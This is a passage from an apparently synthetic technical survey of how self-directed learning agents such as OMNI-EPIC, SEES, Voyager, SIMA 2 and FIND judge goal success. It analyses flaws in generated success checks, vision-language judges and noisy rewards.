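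This argument, like the one for ELLM's loose matching, is more convincing for practice than for a record of mastered goals. Someone may later rely on the entry "tidy up the kitchen" without knowing how the judge interpreted it. Storing the rubric or the judge's reasons with each entry would reduce that risk. For example, someone who read "tidy up the kitchen: knife in drawer" would know that the judge's reason covered only the knife and that the chairs might still need checking.

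## Success checks written as code by a language model: OMNI-EPIC and SEES

A language model that applies a rubric has to interpret every attempt. In a simulator, a generated checker avoids this because the model interprets the goal only once, when it translates the goal into code that reads the simulator's state. The goals can be free text, as in LMA3, but the model writes a programmed test for each one, like the tests people wrote for CookingWorld's 69 hand-coded goals.

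### How OMNI-EPIC builds a task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that invents tasks and the simulated worlds in which to practise them. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. The system trains a separate policy for each task, so the system as a whole, rather than any one policy, sets the goals.

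OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that starts with three plain-language descriptions. Each later entry contains a description, the program that creates the task's world, and a record of whether the robot learned the task. To invent a new task, the system picks an entry at random, retrieves the most similar ones, including failures, and shows them to a language model called the task generator. The task generator proposes a new task that should be interesting but not too hard for the robot to learn. The task's description usually covers the objects, the success condition, the rewards and the events that end an attempt.

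Another language model, the environment generator, turns this description into Python code for the physics simulator PyBullet. The code places and moves the objects, calculates rewards and ends the attempt when necessary. Its `get_success` function is the goal checker. If the program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. This catches broken code, but not a program that runs and tests the wrong thing.

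Another language-model call compares the new task with similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting. Otherwise, the system trains the robot by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved. After training, `get_success` determines whether the task enters the archive as learned. A failed task goes back to the environment generator, which can change the rewards or simplify the world. If the robot still fails after a set number of revisions, the system archives the task as failed. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the system discarded one as uninteresting.

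### Code instead of a vision-language judge

Faldor and colleagues first tried a vision-language model as the checker. They gave it a snapshot of the robot for every second of the attempt, the task description and the environment's code. It wasn't accurate enough in preliminary tests, so they switched to generated code. They don't report error rates. The prompt may have contributed to the inaccuracy, because it told the model to make an educated guess when unsure and, on the next line, to answer that the robot had failed.

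They also acknowledge that code can check fewer kinds of goals. A vision-language judge could check goals such as tidying a room or doing a backflip, while a programmer would struggle to express "arrange the boxes to resemble an elephant" in coordinates. They expected such judges to become accurate enough in time, and later agents tested that expectation.

The generated checks were not very accurate either, at least when compared with human judgment. Fifty people watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and said whether it had succeeded. They agreed with `get_success` 72.7% of the time. That is a weak result, because the check passed 16 of the 22 tasks the robot trained on in the detailed run (also 72.7%), so someone who answered "yes" to every video from that run would have agreed with it just as often. The overall rate also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives.

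### Where the translation goes wrong

Faldor and colleagues print the full code for many tasks, so anyone can compare a goal with its check. Several checks are sensible. The one for "jump from static platform to static platform to cross lava", for example, tests whether the robot is within 1.5 metres of the centre of a platform three metres wide. Other checks differ from their task descriptions in ways that would change whether an attempt counts as a success. The mismatches in this table come from reading the code, not from the paper's own analysis.

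| Goal in words | What the code tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a bridge with gaps to reach a platform | The robot is within 0.25 m of the platform's centre | Rejects a robot standing anywhere else on the platform |
| Push a cube entirely into a target zone | The cube's centre is in the zone | Accepts a cube that is half outside |
| Push a cube into a target zone | The robot's centre is in the zone | Accepts a robot that left the cube behind |
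| Knock over a tower so that no blocks are stacked | The highest and lowest blocks differ by at most one block's height | Can accept blocks stacked two high |
| Climb on a box and jump on top of a wall | The robot is touching the wall | Accepts a robot that drives up to the wall |

In the first row, the platform is 3 metres long, 3 metres wide and 0.5 metres thick, but the code mistakenly halves the thickness instead of the width. The robot therefore counts as having arrived on only about 2% of the platform's surface. It learned the task despite this far too strict check, probably because its reward increased as it approached the centre.

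The check in the second row affects both what the robot can do and how the system scores it. The cube is 2 metres wide and the zone has a radius of 3 metres, so the cube fits entirely inside only if its centre is within about 1.6 to 1.8 metres of the middle. But the attempt ends as soon as the cube's centre crosses the edge of the zone, when about half the cube is still outside, so a robot that pushes the cube in from outside can never get it fully inside.

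The third error is harder to spot. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```python
def distance_to(thing):
    return distance(robot.position, thing.position)

def get_success():
    cube_distance = distance_to(target_zone)
    return cube_distance < 3.0
```

The helper function that `get_success` calls always measures distance to the zone from the robot, although the variable name in `get_success` suggests that the distance is measured from the cube. A robot that ignores the cube and drives into the zone would therefore pass. The code doesn't show whether the trained robot ever did this.

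Faldor and colleagues argue that `get_success` is less vulnerable to reward hacking than the reward function because the robot never trains on it. For the task "run forward", the reward function might reward speed and a natural gait, while the success check only tests whether the robot has gone far enough. Keeping them separate helps if a robot finds a trick that satisfies only the reward function. In the cube task, however, the same model wrote both functions, and both call the faulty helper, so the reward function rewards the robot for moving itself into the zone and the success check counts that as success.

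The verdict also affects later tasks. Once the archive lists "push a cube into a target zone" as learned, the task generator can propose harder pushing tasks, and the robot can start them from a policy that only drives into a zone. Similarly, a false success in LMA3 can become part of later goals.

Revising failed tasks may add to the problem. The environment generator rewrites the program that contains the success check, so a revision can make the check more lenient as well as the task easier. The first pass puts the task in the archive as learned, while a failure leads to another revision, so the loop favours lenient checks. If one new check in ten were loose enough for the robot to pass without doing the task, a task beyond the robot's ability would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three versions. How often this happens in practice is an open question.

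#### Crossing a bridge

One of OMNI-EPIC's tasks is to cross a bridge 50 metres long and 5 metres wide while jumping over logs that roll towards the robot. If we measure x from the start of the bridge, the generated check amounts to one line:

```python
def get_success(robot):
    return robot.x > 50
```

This line distinguishes a robot that has crossed the bridge, and so travelled 50 metres, from one that fell off early or stopped halfway. But it leaves out conditions that matter in other attempts.

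| What the robot does | Has it crossed as described? | x > 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps the logs and stops half a metre before the end | Most people would say yes | No |
| Jumps the logs and runs off the far end | Arguably | Yes |
| Drives past the logs along the edge of the bridge, without jumping | No | Yes |
| Falls off the side and carries on below the bridge | No | Yes |

The description includes only water beyond the bridge, so the check requires the robot's centre to be past the last point where it could stand. A policy trained to pass this check learns to run off the end of the bridge.

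The third attempt is possible because each log is only 2 metres long and starts in the middle of the bridge, which leaves 1.5 metres free on either side. The problem is partly in the description, which includes an instruction to jump over the logs but a success condition that mentions only reaching the end. The check tests the success condition and not the instruction. Two judges reading the description could also disagree about this attempt.

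In the last case, the check relies on other generated code. A separate function ends the attempt if the robot drops below the middle of the bridge's deck, so a robot in the water shouldn't get as far as x = 50. If that function had an error, `get_success` would not catch it. A more faithful check would record the robot's path and require it to stay above the deck, jump over any log in its way and stop on the last metre. That check would need more code, which could introduce other mistakes.

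### SEES: generated checks on tasks with a known answer

The tasks that OMNI-EPIC invents have no official check, so `get_success` can be compared only with human opinion. *SEES* (2026) offers a more precise measurement, on kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. People assigned the long tasks, such as putting leftovers in a bowl and storing it in the fridge, but the system chooses which part of each task to practise. It breaks the task into steps, finds the step at which the robot most often fails, and practises that step in simulation.

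GPT-5.6 Sol writes the check for each step from the instruction, the identifiers of the relevant objects, and documentation for functions that query the simulator. To check a grasp, for example, the code can call an existing function that reports whether the robot is holding a given object. The robot earns a reward of 1 when the check has returned true for three consecutive time steps, and 0 otherwise. The generated check therefore determines the training reward, unlike `get_success` in OMNI-EPIC.

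The system also runs the check on every starting state and discards those that already pass. This prevents the robot from succeeding by doing nothing, as an agent could in ScienceWorld when its goal was the salt already in the kitchen. OMNI-EPIC's code for pushing a cube entirely into a zone has no such safeguard. It places the cube and the zone at random, so the cube's centre will start inside the zone in roughly one attempt in 80.

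To measure the accuracy of its generated checks, *SEES* compared them with official checks on 900 recorded attempts, 50 at each of 18 single-step tasks. The two sets of checks agreed on 97.8% of individual time steps and on the outcome of 95.9% of attempts. For 13 tasks, they agreed on every outcome.

The disagreements were therefore concentrated in the other five tasks. About 37 of the 900 attempts had different outcomes, and all of them came from these tasks' 250 attempts, so the error rate there averaged about 15%. The paper doesn't identify the five tasks or explain what went wrong, but its other figures give a clue. The generated checks recognised 96.4% of the states that the official checks counted as complete. Their balanced accuracy, the average of this figure and the share of incomplete states they correctly rejected, was 98.2%. The second share must then be

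2 × 98.2% − 96.4% = 100%

or at least 99.8% if we allow for rounding. The generated checks hardly ever accepted a state that the official ones rejected, so most of the 37 disagreements were probably missed successes. A check that required a drawer to be fully shut, when the official one accepted nearly shut, would produce this pattern.

When an agent rarely succeeds, this error is better than accepting failures as successes, because false positives can easily outnumber real successes. After three rounds of practice, success on the benchmark's single-step tasks rose from 47.2% to 55.7% for one robot policy and from 66.4% to 70.3% for another. The evaluation used the benchmark's own checks, so merely learning to satisfy faulty generated checks would not have raised the score.

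*SEES* also tested a vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 243 attempts at steps within longer tasks. The judge saw images from three cameras and had to decide after every short burst of actions whether the robot had finished. It declared a false success in 17.7% of the attempts. This was a different test on different attempts, and repeated questions give a judge more chances to be wrong, but the result is consistent with the early tests with OMNI-EPIC.

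The difference between 72.7% and 95.9% doesn't show that generated checks improved by that much in two years, because the two figures measure different things. The higher figure compares code with code, on short instructions for which a correct test and documented functions already existed. The lower one compares code with the judgments of people who watched videos of tasks that a model had invented, in worlds that a model had also built. A better language model surely accounts for some of the difference, but "turn on the sink" is also much easier to translate into code than "destroy the tower until no blocks are stacked". The 900 attempts also came from a policy that had never trained on the generated checks, so training had not pushed it toward states where the generated and existing checks disagree.

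### When the code is the goal

OMNI-EPIC starts with a description and translates it into code. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* (Pourcel and colleagues, 2024), a language model instead writes each goal directly as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of how difficult and how learnable the goal is. A single agent trains on all the goals and chooses among them by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a larger share of the goals were learnable than with a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to a single agent.

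If the code is the goal, the check can't mistranslate it. The faulty cube test correctly tests for driving into a zone. The error reappears when someone names the goal "push the cube" and relies on the agent being able to do that. The share of learnable goals doesn't reveal this problem, since a goal whose code is too lenient may be especially easy to learn.

Davidson and colleagues' game programs also express goals as code, but the researchers who translated game descriptions into these programs could drop unclear ones. An automatic loop would need an added step to filter out unclear descriptions.

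### What an overseer can check

A generated check is much easier to audit than a language-model judge. It gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same states, so judging an attempt ten times can't produce one more generous verdict, as it might with LMA3's judge. If the system has stored its attempts, an overseer who finds a mistake can correct the code, rerun it on all of them and remove the false successes from the archive. An overseer can also construct a state with an obvious answer, such as a robot inside the zone and a cube outside, and see whether the check gets it right. Designers can have the system run such tests before training begins.

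The same consistency makes a mistranslation more damaging, since the faulty cube check will reward every robot that drives into the zone. Because a model invented the task, nobody wrote down the right answer in advance, so the overseer has to work it out from the description, which may itself be unclear.

Reading the code also takes more care than its length suggests. In one OMNI-EPIC task, the robot must clear a building site by putting bricks, metal and wood into separate bins. The `get_success` function checks only whether every piece has been marked as placed and the robot is back at its starting point. The reward function marks a piece as placed once the robot has touched it and it touches the correct bin. The bins, defined elsewhere in the program, are solid blocks. An overseer has to read all three parts to discover that nothing can go into a bin and that leaning a plank against the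 correct one counts as placing it.

Code makes some omissions easier to see. If the goal is to slice a potato thinly enough to fry, a generated check might test only whether the potato is sliced. That check is as wrong as a judge's unfounded "yes", but anyone who compares the code with the goal can see that the check ignores thickness.

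## Judging from game state or from video: Voyager and SIMA 2

A generated checker works only if its code can query the environment. Most commercial games don't give outside programs access to their internal state, and a robot in a real kitchen has no list of object positions to look up. A language-model judge can work without such access, but it needs a record of the attempt, and even a very capable model can't judge what the record leaves out. The judge in Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, gets a text summary of the game's true state, while the judge in SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, gets a video of the screen.

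### Voyager: a critic that reads the inventory

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that sets its own tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as "Mine 3 wood logs", and then writes a program to carry it out. A separate GPT-4 call, the critic, decides whether the program worked. If it did, Voyager adds the program to a skill library for later programs to reuse. If not, GPT-4 rewrites the program. After four unsuccessful programs, Voyager records the task as failed and moves on. GPT-4's weights never change, so the critic's verdicts affect the agent only through the library, the rewrites and the lists of completed and failed tasks.

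After each attempt, the critic receives the task and a text summary of the game state. The summary covers what the agent is carrying and wearing, its health, hunger and position, the types of block nearby and the contents of chests it has opened. The critic returns its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, after a failure, a critique that suggests what to do next. In one example from its prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the agent has six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe. The verdict is false, and the critique suggests using a crafting table, three planks and two sticks. GPT-4 receives the critique before it rewrites the program.

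The facts in the summary come directly from the game, so they are reliable. But the critic receives only the final state, whereas LMA3's judge receives a log of the whole episode. The critic therefore has to infer many events from their effects, and its prompt includes examples of how to do this.

| Task | Evidence of success in the prompt's example | An attempt that the same reasoning would wrongly pass |
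|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | The flesh is left over from an earlier fight |
| Mine 3 wood logs | At least three logs in the inventory | The agent already had the logs |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks | The agent is standing near someone else's field |
| Eat one item of food | A full hunger bar | The bar was already full |

The attempts in the last column are inferences from the prompt. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the critic makes such mistakes, or any other error rate. Voyager may well have leftover items, because it keeps its inventory from one task to the next, even when it dies. The task generator reduces the risk, since it receives the inventory and is instructed to propose something new.

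The designers also left nearby creatures out of the critic's summary because they considered this information irrelevant to whether a task was complete. For "Kill 1 zombie", it could have shown that the zombie was still there.

Wang and colleagues describe only one misjudgement, a false negative. Spiders drop string when they die, but the critic sometimes failed to recognise string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A judge given accurate information about the game can therefore still be wrong if it fails to infer what that information implies.

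#### Choosing goals the critic can check

Voyager avoids setting many goals that its critic can't check. The task generator's instructions exclude tasks that the player's status can't confirm, such as "Placing 4 torches" or digging a hole of a given shape. They rule out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, even though the critic's prompt includes an example about planting.

This rule makes the verdicts more reliable, but it excludes much of what people do in Minecraft. When the researchers wanted Voyager to build a house and a portal, people did part of the work. In one arrangement, a person acted as the critic by looking at the structure and describing what was wrong with it. This was necessary because the version of GPT-4 they had accepted only text, and a list of nearby block types doesn't show whether a wall has a gap.

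Checking the inventory also makes some impossible goals harmless. The task generator sometimes proposes a "copper sword", which doesn't exist in the game and so can never appear in the inventory. A critic that checks for it there will never mark the goal as achieved, as with the invented substances in ScienceWorld.

#### What the 73% drop measures

Without the critic, Voyager discovered 73% fewer items. The full agent found an average of 63 different items over three runs of 160 prompting rounds each, so a 73% drop would leave about 17. AutoGPT, which treats a subgoal as complete if its code runs without an error, found about 19, but it also lacked Voyager's skill library and task generator.

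This drop reflects the loss of both early stopping and the critic's advice, so it doesn't measure the critic's accuracy. The version without a critic received no critiques and wrote four programs for every task, because it had no signal for when to stop. If it had the same 160 rounds, it could attempt at most 40 tasks, while the full agent could move on as soon as the critic accepted a program. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic's role in deciding when to move on and when to try again.

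The item counts come from the game rather than the critic, so a lenient critic could not have inflated them directly. They show that the critic's verdicts were good enough to be useful. The researchers could have measured how much the critic's mistakes reduced performance by replacing it with a programmed checker on tasks that code can test, but they did not report such a comparison.

### Early judges that watched video

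In the same year, researchers were already training models to judge attempts from video. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) treated judging success as answering a yes-or-no question about a short clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Du also led the work on ELLM, but no agent in the success-detector study set its own goals; people supplied the tasks and labelled the attempts.

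The researchers fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on human labels in three settings: a simulated household, a real robot arm and videos people recorded from their own point of view. The household data alone contained about 547,000 attempts. The model saw eight frames from each clip, which lasted about seven seconds.

The robot and household experiments used different rules to combine verdicts on clips into a verdict on a whole attempt. For the robot's tasks, the final arrangement of objects defined success, so an attempt counted only if the model's answer was no for the first clip and yes for the last. This prevented the robot from getting credit for a state that already held when it started. In the household, where some goals were about behaviour, a yes for any clip was enough. That rule can credit something that happened halfway through and left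 no trace, but it also produces more false positives.

Fine-tuned Flamingo performed better than purpose-built reward models when the wording of the task or the appearance of the scene changed. The videos recorded by people were harder to judge, and Du and colleagues left them for future work. General-purpose models have improved much since then, and designers now often use them as judges without training them on labelled attempts. A better model can recognise more in each frame, but it can't recover what happened between frames.

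### SIMA 2: practice scored from the screen

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays games from images of the screen, using keyboard and mouse actions, with no access to the game's internal state. The team trained the agent's core, a version of Google's Gemini model, on recordings of people playing. They then tested whether the agent could improve through its own practice, with the help of two other Gemini models.

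The first, the task setter, gives the agent instructions that it can probably carry out from its current position in the game. Its input includes the agent's scores on earlier tasks, so it can concentrate on weak skills. The second Gemini model, the reward model, scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent is then trained on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

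In SIMA 2's full loop, the system as a whole sets its own goals without a person, as in OMNI-EPIC, though the agent itself doesn't invent the tasks. Unlike OMNI-EPIC, SIMA 2 learns from the verdicts of a vision-language judge.

#### The gains, and what measured them

The team tried self-improvement in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and in photorealistic worlds that the Genie 3 model generates as the player moves through them. The agent had not seen either in training.

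| Experiment | Reported gain | What measured it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of tasks in ASKA | From success on less than a quarter of the tasks to success on all of them | The reward model |
| Open practice in ASKA | Much further progress through the game's technology tree, up to building a shelter within an hour | Progress in the game, with people giving the instructions |
| Practice in Genie 3's urban worlds | Higher scores on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural worlds it had not practised in | The reward model |

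People supplied the fixed set of tasks, such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire", so the experiment tested the judge on assigned goals. By the end, the agent's average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. The agent may have become better than they were at these short tasks, or training may have adapted it to the rubric, for example by removing small detours that a human player wouldn't bother to avoid. The same model gave the training scores and the final scores, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

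The technology-tree test is better evidence, because whether the village has a shelter doesn't depend on the reward model. After practising only on tasks from the task setter, the agent got considerably further than SIMA 2 had before this practice. The test shows that the scores were accurate enough overall to teach useful skills, but not how many attempts that scored above 50 were failures.

#### How well the reward model agrees with people

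The SIMA 2 paper reports that the team adjusted the reward model's rubric so that its scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts. For each preference, a person chose the better of two attempts at a task. The paper does not report how often the reward model's judgments of whether an attempt succeeded match those of human raters.

Matching such pairs is a weaker requirement than recognising success. Suppose the agent gathers the berries in one attempt and stops just short of the bush in another. A reward model that scored these attempts 80 and 60 would order them as a person would but count both as successes, while one that scored them 45 and 20 would count both as failures. Checking whether 50 is the right threshold requires labels of success and failure. The SIMA Team collected such labels from people and had programmed checks for some tasks in ASKA, so it had two possible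 ways to measure the judge.

Including directness in the score creates a related problem. An agent that wanders before gathering the berries could lose enough points to fall below 50, and the attempt would count as a failure even though the agent gathered them. Favoring direct play may be useful for training, but a designer who wants a record of which goals the agent can reach would want separate scores for success and directness.

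#### Other checks grade the headline results

The paper's best-known result is that SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor and comes close to human performance in the games it trained on. This result was measured without the reward model. In research environments, code read the true state. In commercial games, programs looked for on-screen text, such as a message that the player has collected wood. Where neither method was possible, five people independently rated each video, because raters didn't always agree.

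These evaluations also measured the agent before it began to improve itself. Until then, its reinforcement learning rewards came from verification functions, not the Gemini judge. The headline result is therefore strong evidence of SIMA 2's skill at assigned tasks, but not of the judge's reliability. The natural next step would have been to grade the self-improved agent in ASKA with the same programmed checks, so that its grades did not come from the judge used to train it, but the SIMA Team does not report doing this.

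Such a comparison would be much harder in Genie 3, which generates each image from what came before and has no inventory or list of objects that a program could read. Checking the reward model there requires people to watch the videos.

### FIND: one picture before and one after

FIND, a system for a real robot arm, supplies some of the measurements missing for SIMA 2. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the robot eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, or hanging a mug on a mug tree and taking it off. The robot chooses which task to practise but can't invent new ones. A vision-language model identifies the tasks possible in the current scene, and the system favours those the robot has recently failed at most often. If the robot has succeeded at one possible task in 40% of recent attempts and at another in 90%, it is six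 times as likely to practise the first.

The judge receives the instruction and two pictures, taken by the same camera just before and just after the attempt, and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. This result is the reward, and it also updates the success rate used to choose tasks. The robot therefore practises a task less if the judge wrongly reports success, and keeps practising a task it can already do if the judge wrongly reports failure.

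Fang and colleagues tested five current models as judges on 100 pairs of pictures that people had labelled. GPT-5.6 Terra, which they then used on the robot, judged all 100 correctly, and the other four got 95 to 98 right. All five did much better than the vision-language judge in *SEES*, but that judge had to give a verdict many times during each attempt, while FIND's judge gives one verdict at the end, about large objects on a table in front of a fixed camera.

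The judge could still pass some failures despite its perfect score on 100 pairs. The paper doesn't give the number of failures in the sample. If there were 50, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would extend to about 7%. The robot succeeded in 55% of attempts before practice. At that success rate, about 95% of the accepted attempts would be real successes even if the judge passed 7% of failures. The share would be lower for harder tasks, which the robot practises most.

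People also graded the robot on separate attempts that were not used in training. Across five training runs, the success rate they measured rose from 55% to 71.9%, which shows that the robot really improved. The judge's own running count ended at 70.4%. The closeness of the two final figures is weaker evidence that the judge was accurate, because they come from different attempts and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. If the judge had passed 10% of failures and rejected 10% of successes, it would have recorded a true rate of 71.9% as 67.5%, less than three points below the 70.4% it reported. The judge's count varied by more than that from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

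FIND suggests that vision-language models are now accurate enough to judge short tasks with clearly visible results, as Faldor and colleagues had expected. But Fang and colleagues chose all eight tasks in advance, and an agent that invents its own goals will sometimes choose one whose result the camera can't show.

### What pictures cannot show

Suppose an agent in a game sets itself the goal of putting out a campfire. The judge has a video from the agent's point of view, and in the last frame the fire is out. Even in this seemingly easy case, the video may lack three kinds of fact.

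Some facts are hidden because the game doesn't show them on the screen. The fire may look dead while the game still stores it as burning low. More commonly, the hidden fact is what the agent is carrying. A game may show the full inventory only when the player opens a menu, so an agent could gather ten stones without the total appearing on the screen. Voyager's critic would get that total in its text summary. A judge working from video could count the stones as the agent picked them up, but its count would be wrong if it missed one. On-screen messages help, and the SIMA Team's programmed checks rely on them, but games show messages only for events their designers chose to announce.

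Other facts could be seen but are outside the camera's view. If the agent throws water at the fire and turns away before the water lands, the video never shows the result. A fixed camera, like FIND's, avoids this problem as long as nothing blocks its view, though it can't see into a closed drawer. A judge that sees one frame per second can also miss a quick movement, and a judge with only two pictures sees none of the attempt itself.

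The hardest thing to tell is whether the agent caused the result. If it started to rain while the agent stood beside the campfire, the video might show the agent approaching, the flames shrinking and the fire going out. A judge could easily mistake this for success, and the reward would teach the agent to stand near fires. A picture from before the attempt can show whether the fire was already out, but not whether the agent or the rain put it out.

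Cause matters in FIND too. Suppose the robot's goal is to take the mug off the mug tree, and it knocks the mug off with its elbow. The two pictures show the mug on the tree and then on the table, just as they would if the robot had lifted it off carefully. If the goal requires a careful lift, a judge that has only the two pictures can't tell that the robot failed, whereas a video would show how the mug came off.

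The SIMA Team's programmed checks partly guard against accidental success. For some tasks, the text that signals success must stay on the screen for several seconds. For others, the agent may take only a limited number of actions after completing the task. An agent that opens the right menu by pressing random keys will usually fail these tests because it doesn't stop. The tests provide useful evidence of intention by showing whether the agent behaves as if it knows it has finished, but an agent that waited beside the campfire in the rain would still pass.

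#### Matching the evidence to the goal

Voyager's text summary also fails to show cause, since rotten flesh in the inventory doesn't show who killed the zombie or when. It leaves out most of what a picture shows at a glance, such as whether four torches stand around a door. Whether a record covers the events or only the final state matters more than whether it is text or pictures. A log that lists each blow and the zombie's death would show who killed it and when, and a continuous video might too.

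A designer who can record both game state and video could give the judge both. In Minecraft, for example, the inventory would confirm that the agent has a new pickaxe, and a video would confirm that the torches are in place. Where only one is available, the designer can restrict the goals to those whose results it would show, as Wang and colleagues did. The SIMA 2 paper describes a task setter that looks for achievable tasks, but it doesn't mention requiring the result to be visible on the screen.

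A designer could also let the judge answer that it cannot tell. Voyager's critic and FIND's judge must return yes or no, and SIMA 2's reward model must return a score on one side of 50 or the other, so each has to guess when the evidence is missing. With a third answer, the system could leave the attempt out of training and the record of mastered goals. The agent still wouldn't learn to put out campfires from attempts whose outcome the judge couldn't see, but it wouldn't learn a false skill either. If most attempts at a goal ended in this answer, the designer would know that the judge needs different evidence for that goal.

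## What wrong rewards do to learning: experiments with noisy vision-language rewards

A judge's error rate doesn't show how much its errors will harm the agent that learns from them. ELLM's agents explored fairly well even though their learned captioner often confused one achievement with another. By contrast, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that agents often learned less with rewards from a vision-language model than without them, and attributed much of this to false positives. People wrote all the instructions in their experiments, so the agents didn't set their own goals.

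### High scores for attempts that don't match

The agents play Crafter, Minigrid (where the agent must touch objects in a given order) and Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game set in rooms full of traps). A written walkthrough gives the agent one instruction at a time, such as "climb down the middle ladder". As in ELLM, the reward is the cosine similarity between the attempt and the instruction, but here a vision-language model works directly from the game's images. One version of the model receives only the latest frame, and another receives a sequence of recent frames.

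To test the scores, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of attempts and instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched. They played the attempt backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two pairs, then swapped the order of the attempts or removed one. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores, even though they had been trained on similar pairs as examples of mismatches. For example, a video of an onion going into the oven has a lot in common with the sentence "cook the onion without using the oven".

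During training, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge was rewarded across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, agents scored 24.9 with only the game's own reward, 12.4 when the single-frame model added rewards, and 55.5 when they instead received a novelty reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The differences in Montezuma's Revenge were in the same direction but much smaller.

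The agents with vision-language rewards also did badly in Crafter, but this is weaker evidence about judging errors because the fixed walkthrough was a handicap too. It had no instruction for zombie attacks. Crafter does show that a test on recorded data can reveal little about how well a model judges an agent that is still learning. On recordings of expert play, 98% of the pairs that the single-frame model accepted were real matches, but a learning agent gets into situations that experts never do.

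### One kind of error at a time

A real vision-language model makes several kinds of error at once. To separate them, Huang and colleagues built simulated reward models for Montezuma's Revenge that read the agent's position from the game's internal state. The perfect version rewards each step of the walkthrough, in order. The "near-miss" version also gives small rewards for coming within a set distance of a target. The "order-blind" version rewards a later step even if the agent has skipped the earlier ones. To succeed, the agent must leave through a particular door, which requires a key.

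| Rewards added to the game's own | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 0.287 ± 0.048 | 100% |
| Novelty | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| Novelty and perfect instruction rewards | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
| Novelty and near-miss rewards | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| Novelty and order-blind rewards | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |

The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner. Both kinds of false positive lowered it significantly. With near-miss rewards, the agent kept falling off cliffs close to a target. With order-blind rewards, it kept walking towards the door without the key, even with the novelty reward, although completing every step would still have earned the maximum. The spread in these two rows is at least as large as the average, so some runs went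 far better than others.

The table has no row in which the reward model misses only some successes. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty reward as the extreme case, in which the reward model misses all of them. That agent scored 0.550, only slightly below the 0.608 it scored when it also had perfect instruction rewards. But without the novelty reward, perfect instruction rewards raised the success rate from 0% to 100%, and a reward model that missed every success would have left it at 0%. The experiment therefore shows that missed successes do little harm when something else keeps the agent exploring.

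A second test varied the amount of each type of error. One reward model left out x% of the rewarding states, and the other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. False positives again did more harm. However, the two percentages aren't equivalent, because removing a tenth of a short list of rewards is a much smaller change than adding rewards to a tenth of the map.

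### BiMI: fewer and stricter rewards

Huang and colleagues' remedy is BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), which gives the reward

r = max(1[score ≥ q] − f, 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity score reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is chosen so that about 90% of a set of true matches pass, so the reward model rejects about one real success in ten by design. The agent receives the reward for each instruction only once, so it can't accumulate small scores for doing something vaguely related.

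The term f is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model marked this instruction as fulfilled. If it marked "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 40% of steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.6, because such frequent detections are probably false alarms.

The next table gives the scores with the single-frame reward model.

| Game | Original rewards | BiMI | BiMI and novelty | Novelty alone |
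|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.142 | 0.162 | 0.267 | 0.174 |
| Minigrid | 12.4 | 37.5 | 57.7 | 55.5 |
| Crafter | 9.40 | 7.95 | 11.0 | 19.7 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, but an agent with only the novelty reward did almost as well as one with both. The instructions clearly improved on novelty alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, BiMI made the agent worse, because the agent must drink water repeatedly to survive, and f reduces the reward for anything the agent does often. An autotelic agent that practises one skill many times could have the same problem.

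*MARVL* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot manipulation. It estimates the background level of the similarity scores from the first 10,000 steps and suppresses scores below a threshold, so that agents can't accumulate reward from the small positive scores given to irrelevant actions.

### Why a false success usually costs more

The argument that false positives are worse than false negatives depends on four premises. The first is that success is rare, so most of the attempts a judge could get wrong are failures. If an agent slices the yellow potato in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge gets 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong, it misses five successes and counts 95 failures as successes.

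Next, a missed success has to leave the agent roughly unchanged, so that it delays learning but the agent still learns the right thing. With success rate p and false-negative rate β, the average wait for a rewarded success is 1 / (p(1 − β)) attempts. At a success rate of 5%, a judge that misses half of all successes doubles the wait from 20 attempts to 40.

A false success, by contrast, reinforces behavior the agent can repeat. If the judge wrongly accepts a sliced red potato once, it will probably do so again, and each reward makes the agent more likely to choose a red potato.

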